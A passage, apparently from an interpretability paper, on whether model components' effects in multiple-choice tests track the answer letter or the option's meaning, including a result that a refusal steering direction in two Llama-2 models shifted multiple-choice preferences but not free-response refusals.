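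Whether the letter or the meaning had the larger effect varied with the task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the letter again had the larger effect on average, although in Qwen the meaning again did. On judgements of whether an action is bad, acceptable or good, the meaning had the larger effect under all five new assignments. The judgement test used layers near the middle of three of the four models, and the effect at half depth also followed the meaning more than the letter on the original dataset. The difference may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the task.

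The same reassignment of letters to options can test a component that patching or ablation has identified. If the component's effect follows the letter rather than the option's content, the component may only help to produce the output symbol. Even if the effect follows the content, it may not extend to ordinary text. When Gao and colleagues tested published steering directions on two Llama-2 models, the refusal direction greatly increased the models' preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in their free responses.
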